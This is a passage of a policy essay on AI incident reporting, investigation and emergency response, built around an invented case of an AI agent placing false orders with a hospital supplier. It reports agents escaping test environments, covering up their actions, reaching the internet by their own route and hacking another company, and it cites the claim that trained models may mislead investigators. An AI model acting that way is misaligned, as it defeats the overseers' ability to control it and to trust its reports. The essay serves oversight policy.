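In Europe, the reporting deadline depends largely on how the agent reached the supplier. If the agent used a public order form, as Anthropic's model did with the visa applications, it did not compromise a computer, so the Code's five-day limit for reporting cybersecurity breaches probably would not apply. The developer could also argue that the AI Act does not cover a model it has never released.

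The federal requirement is weaker than its row suggests. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the task force called disclosure a national security obligation but specified no penalty or means of enforcement.

None of these deadlines would shorten the twelve days. Hoefer points out that such a case has several stages, and the reporting laws set a deadline only for the last, from discovery to notice. The supplier knew on the first day that its orders had gone wrong, but not that an AI agent was responsible. In November the federal task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Such encouragement will achieve little if victims can't tell that an AI agent was involved.

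### Near misses and internal use

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The airline warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn those at other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA flight made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The best reason to collect near misses is that the information that could prevent an accident often exists beforehand, inside one company.

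AI developers have plenty of near misses to report. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a May 2026 METR report that documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. These incidents included escapes from test environments and attempts by agents to cover up their actions. A state office with a handful of staff could easily overlook an important incident among hundreds of reports. Legislators could reduce this risk by asking for a prompt report only when an agent has affected somebody else's systems, and a quarterly summary of everything else. As with hospitals' weekly reports, officials would notice if a summary didn't arrive.

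*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would define incidents by a developer's own safety claims instead of a list of events. Before deploying a model, the developer would write a "national security case" explaining why it is safe enough, and any event that weakened a claim in the case would be a reportable incident. If the developer had claimed that its agents could not contact outside companies without approval, the first false order would have disproved that claim and been reportable, whether or not it hurt anyone. This definition would keep up with the technology because each new model would come with new claims. But a developer could limit what it had to report by claiming very little, so an official would have to be able to reject a weak case. The rule would also need to cover internal use, since the proposal asks for the case only before deployment.

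Developers will object that reports on internal models would reveal unreleased products and research methods to competitors. That concern is reasonable, and a state office that held descriptions of unrepaired weaknesses in the most capable models would also be a valuable target for hackers. The office would need secure systems before it received the first report, but legislatures seldom fund the reporting duties they create. A broad rule would also need an exception, like California's, for behaviour that a test was meant to provoke.

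Even a well-designed reporting duty on frontier developers would miss some dangerous incidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapted its strategy as it spread. If someone released such a worm, the developer of the underlying model might never see a record of it. Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to extend along the whole supply chain and to depend on how autonomously a system acts, where it operates and which tools it can use. That would cover thousands of ordinary businesses, so it is probably better to start with the few companies that have the most capable agents and give everyone else an easy way to report voluntarily.

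### Independent investigation

A company investigating its own agent can usually find the technical fault. It is less likely to conclude that its managers ignored a warning, or that its training methods taught the agent to behave this way. METR wants outsiders to investigate the role of training by looking for the training runs that rewarded the behaviour. The most thorough method is to retrain a model without part of the data and see whether the behaviour disappears. METR concedes that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower first inquiry to establish the basic facts sooner.

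Retraining large models is expensive, so governments should reserve full investigations for a few events a year. For the hospital supplier, a short inquiry into why the agent could place orders and why nobody noticed would probably be enough.

Deciding who should investigate is harder. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposes an independent board. Aviation has one, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't write rules or punish anyone. The federal testing institute, CAISSI, has more relevant expertise than any other civilian agency, but its staff report informally to the White House, which would make it hard for them to criticise a company the president favoured or clear one he disliked.

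Private investigators are the alternative. On December 3, 2026, the task force and AI company leaders agreed on deadlines for four goals of the White House accord, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). An auditor who already knows a company's systems could start work within hours of an incident. But the company chooses the auditor and could replace it the next year. In discussing pre-release safety assessments, the Institute for Security and Technology noted that with roughly five frontier developers, a government-run system could be both faster and more independent than a new private industry. The same reasoning applies to investigations, provided the government's investigators have fixed terms and publish their findings.

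Investigators need evidence that the agent could not alter, such as network records and the supplier's own logs, because they can't rely entirely on the agent's own account. Matias and Zhang argue that models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for results, have an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise the problem.

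### Tracing agents and keeping records

With better attribution, the supplier could have looked up the source of the strange orders on March 1 and telephoned the developer that morning. In this invented case, that would have saved more time than any reporting deadline.

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA tells developers to route any network access their agents need through a monitored gateway. A developer could build on this inexpensively by publishing its gateways' addresses and a phone number that someone always answers. A more ambitious scheme would give each agent a signed digital identity, linked to its operator, that websites could check. Both methods would work well for an agent that strays while using its normal connection, but badly for one that finds its own route to the internet, as OpenAI's agents did in July, or for a criminal running an open model. Identity checks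 would also make it easier to monitor people who use agents for private purposes, so a law should limit who can look up an operator.

Preserving records is less controversial, but it matters which records are kept. A coalition of more than 120 organisations supports a framework called SAFE, which lists nine kinds of evidence to keep after a reportable event. They include the agent's instructions, its actions, the tools it used, its permissions and any human approvals. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* objects that such a list determines which events institutions can see. If an agent causes harm in a way that leaves none of the listed evidence, officials may have no incident to investigate.

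If a rule takes effect only after a reportable event, the records may already be gone. Anthropic took about two months to detect the false tip that its model sent to the Philadelphia police. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had little left to examine by then. Storing complete logs for six months or a year would be expensive, and the logs would contain personal information about people the agents had dealt with. A developer could keep full records for agents that can act outside the company and shorter summaries for the rest.

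### Candour and accountability

In the hospital case, the facts the government needs to prevent a repetition are the same facts the supplier's lawyers would use to win damages. A safe harbour is meant to encourage companies to report anyway, by promising them reduced legal liability if they do so promptly and candidly.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, set up a reporting programme for pilots after the crash near Dulles, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over. NASA removes the names before anyone else sees a report and sends the pilot proof of filing. The pilot can show that proof if the FAA learns of the violation another way. The FAA may then waive the penalty, but it may still record the violation.

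The arrangement works because one agency learns from mistakes and another punishes them, and because the regulator can still act on evidence it finds itself. Both features would suit AI, but two others would be hard to reproduce. The first is anonymity. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so removing the name from a report hides who wrote it, but an expert could often guess which frontier developer had written an unnamed report. The second is that pilots gain almost nothing from breaking a safety rule. A company may earn billions by releasing a model a month early, so if confessing removed the penalty, some companies might decide the risk was worthwhile.

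The Institute for Security and Technology therefore wants developers to be liable for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as a backstop to their other duties. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, recommends safe harbours combined with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. A law could reconcile these positions by sparing a company regulatory fines for an incident it reported promptly, while leaving victims free to seek compensation. It could withdraw that protection if the company hid evidence, and deny it altogether if the harm was severe.

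In the invented case, a developer that reported on March 15 would pay no fine for the false orders, but would still owe the supplier for its losses. If the engineer's manager had told staff to keep quiet until summer, the developer would lose this protection. Legislators could bar the report itself from use as evidence, so that the supplier's claim doesn't discourage a full report. The supplier would then have to prove its case from its own records and the developer's logs. This would make some claims harder to win in exchange for better reports.

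A new safe harbour needs a body that companies trust to receive their reports. Among US agencies, NIST comes closest to NASA's role because it does not regulate anyone, though CAISI's connection with the White House makes NIST less suitable. State legislatures would have to add their own protection. Matias and Zhang think New York's act gives some companies and people a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend systems that reduce the burden of reporting, and strong rules on conflicts of interest. GovAI proposes only a pilot, which seems right because nobody has yet shown that AI companies would tell a protected recipient more than they now tell the public.

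### Checking the fix

Officials have good reason to ask for evidence that a company has made the repairs it promised after an incident, because companies don't always keep their safety commitments. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that eight of the twenty companies that made safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit had failed to publish the frameworks they promised. In February 2026, Anthropic removed a commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate from its policy, citing the difficulty of acting alone. Both examples involve general commitments rather than repairs after an incident.

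In aviation, when the safety board makes a recommendation, the Department of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days and say whether it will act. An AI regulator could require a plan from the developer within a similar period, then ask an auditor to recreate the conditions of the incident and see whether the agent still misbehaves. The auditor would also need to vary those conditions, because a developer can easily block one website without changing the agent's tendency to look for another.

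Sharing the lessons is risky because a precise account of a weakness also helps attackers. Other developers could therefore receive the details first, and the public after the repair. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have already agreed to exchange safety information. xAI and the Chinese developers would need another channel.

### The first hours

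In a version of this case with one fact changed, the supplier works out on the afternoon of March 1 that an AI agent is responsible, while the false orders are still arriving.

Only the developer can stop the agent quickly, so the most important decision belongs to whoever is on duty there. That person needs authority to shut down valuable work without first finding an executive. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to write a policy that sets the response to particular scenarios in advance and enforces it automatically where possible. Automatic shutdowns will sometimes interrupt harmless work, and a long training or research run can be very expensive to restart. A company will readily accept that expense if an agent is interfering with medical supplies. It will be more tempted to wait when the signs are ambiguous, so the policy should say beforehand what to do in those cases.

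The government's role becomes important if the developer doesn't answer, denies that the agent is its own or has lost control of it. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined the American government's readiness for three dangers: an AI system that escapes control, the theft of a powerful model's weights, and a public model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Its ten recommendations include a hotline staffed by people who could recognise an AI emergency, a dedicated response unit, inspectors based inside AI companies, regular drills and a clear division of work between agencies. In one of its scenarios, employees see the danger coming but don't know which official to tell.

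Two and a half years later, the government has accepted the idea but built only parts of the system. Its 2025 action plan, as quoted in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), called for adding AI to existing emergency doctrine instead of creating something separate. This is cheaper than a new unit and uses people who already know how to run an emergency. But a November NIST report still listed coordination and responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as needing clarification. If these remain unsettled, the supplier might first call the local police, the FBI, CISA or the developer's customer service line.

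No American official has a power designed for stopping a dangerous AI system, so the government has improvised. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) report in *The Next Mythos Moments* that in June 2026 the White House created a voluntary process for companies to share models before release, banned worldwide access to Anthropic's Mythos less than two weeks later, and lifted the restriction at the end of the month. They warn that a government without civilian expertise will tend either to impose a crackdown or to accept whatever has happened. It may also hand the problem to intelligence agencies, which understand threats but prefer secrecy and have little experience of regulating businesses at home. They add that a developer that expects an arbitrary ban may hesitate to tell officials about a dangerous ability.

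*A proposal for an incident regime* would have developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency would coordinate emergency containment if necessary. Afterwards, it could gather the information it needed to investigate and require other developers to strengthen their security against the same threat. In the hospital supplier's case, 24 hours would be too slow unless someone called the developer directly. If weights were stolen, notice within 24 hours could be quick enough to warn cloud companies, which Zhang and colleagues suggest could cut off the computers that a runaway system needs.

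Such an agency would need experts on duty at night and at weekends, and they can earn far more elsewhere. Its powers could also do serious damage if officials used them on poor evidence. A short time limit, written reasons and quick access to a court would reduce that danger without preventing an official from acting in the first hour.

Even a well-run emergency agency can't make up for some missing preparations. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that companies could repair software within weeks of receiving early access to Mythos, whereas vaccines, protective equipment and disease surveillance take much longer. Because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, they also want the government to expand CAISSI and develop tests for open models now, so that officials worried by the next release have test results to consult, not just their fears.

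### China's four-phase plan

China has gone further in treating AI as an ordinary subject of emergency planning. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides the handling of any emergency into four phases, and a national standards committee has applied them to generative AI. The guidelines it issued in September 2025 sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues suggest how the phases could work for the most dangerous models:

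- **Prevention and preparedness:** set thresholds for dangerous abilities, decide which protections each threshold triggers, and open channels between developers and officials.
- **Monitoring and early warning:** test models regularly, watch for suspicious requests, and have computing providers look for AI systems copying themselves.
- **Response and rescue:** restrict access to the model, repair the fault and report it.
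- **Recovery and reconstruction:** investigate without assigning blame, revise the safety policy and rehearse past incidents.

Local officials, ministries and companies already know the four phases from floods and epidemics. This is the system's main attraction, because they would not be using it for the first time in an AI emergency. The United States also has general emergency structures, so the action plan's approach of building on them makes sense.

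China's framework is less complete than this outline suggests. The guidelines are not binding, and Zhang and colleagues say that current rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. They also cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. In early 2026, after the AI agent OpenClaw spread rapidly through companies and local governments, regulators moved quickly to restrict it in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. But the state was telling its own organisations not to use a product, so the episode is weaker evidence of how China would handle an agent that escaped inside a private laboratory.

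### Drills and contacts between countries

Drills are probably the cheapest measure on this list. The developer, the supplier, a state office and a federal agency could rehearse the invented case in a day. They would learn whether the published telephone number works, whether the duty officer is allowed to stop the agent, and whether a state official who receives a confidential report can legally pass it to federal officials. OpenAI sent its warning about the Australian Medicare portal to a general public inbox, and a drill might have revealed beforehand that it had no better contact.

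An exercise can become a performance in which everyone already knows the right answer. Organisers can make it more useful by withholding information, starting it on a Sunday and having one participant fail to respond. Participants should also have to fix any problems it reveals and publish at least a summary of the results, because unpublished results are easy to ignore.

Contacts between countries matter because an AI agent's actions can look like a government's. If an American agent disrupted a hospital supplier in Shanghai, Chinese officials might reasonably suspect a state cyberattack. American officials could prevent retaliation by quickly telling them which company's agent was responsible, which addresses it was using and that nobody had ordered the attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line in 1963 for a similar reason, after slow communication had made the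 Cuban missile crisis more dangerous.

Wasil and colleagues called for a way for governments to send each other urgent warnings about AI, and for unofficial talks among experts. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes closed sessions on measurable "red lines" for AI and on the institutions needed to prevent serious incidents. By late 2026, governments were also discussing the subject. Daws reports that Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations included talks with China among his priorities for the White House task force, and IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (2026) lists a dialogue with China among the administration's recent initiatives.

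Officials will hesitate to tell a rival about a weakness in their country's best models, and either side could send a false message as an attack. The two governments could manage both problems without a treaty by agreeing on a short form that identifies the source and the danger without explaining the flaw, naming the officials who may send it, and testing the connection every month.

### The days after an incident

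If a hospital had run out of an essential drug in the invented case, the public would probably have reacted much more strongly than it did in July 2026. *On using crises to shift political will for AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that when one AI company's agent hacked another AI company, most people saw it as the companies' own problem. People would find it easier to care about a hospital, and legislators would want to know within a day or two what to do.

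The most useful draft law may be a small one. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong essay, describes how the sponsors of the Great American AI Act took the parts on frontier oversight out of their 269-page draft and introduced them as the FRONTIER Act, seven weeks after publishing the draft. Advocates could divide their proposals even more, before an incident. One short bill could add near misses and internal use to an existing reporting duty, another could create an investigation board, and a third could fund both. If an incident exposed a failure to report, legislators could pass the first without waiting for agreement on the other two. But a legislature could also pass only the easiest bill and claim success, so each of the first two should include its own funding rather than depend on the third.

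Organisations also need a plan for their own staff. A memo written for an event in early 2026 urged every AI policy group to keep a checklist of specific tasks for the one to three crises it considered most likely, and to update it twice a year. The memo recommended working backwards from the list. If a task on the first day of a crisis is to brief a committee's staff, someone has to get to know those staff months earlier. The writer published the memo after the Hugging Face breach, saying that some people had found planning based on it very helpful in their response. This praise is second-hand, the breach was fairly small, and nobody has compared groups that used a checklist with groups that didn't. Still, a checklist takes a few days to make, and the relationships it calls for are useful even if no crisis comes.

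The memo acknowledges that the guess about which crisis will happen is likely to be wrong, and that declaring an emergency too soon could damage everyone's credibility. Groups can reduce that risk by agreeing in advance on who will speak. They need at least one person who can explain the technical evidence and another who knows what government can legally do, and both should have a prepared statement that leaves the cause blank. On the first day of the hospital case, nobody outside the developer would know whether the trouble came from an agent, a hacker or a fault in the supplier's software. If a spokesperson wrongly blamed AI, the next warning would be easier to dismiss.
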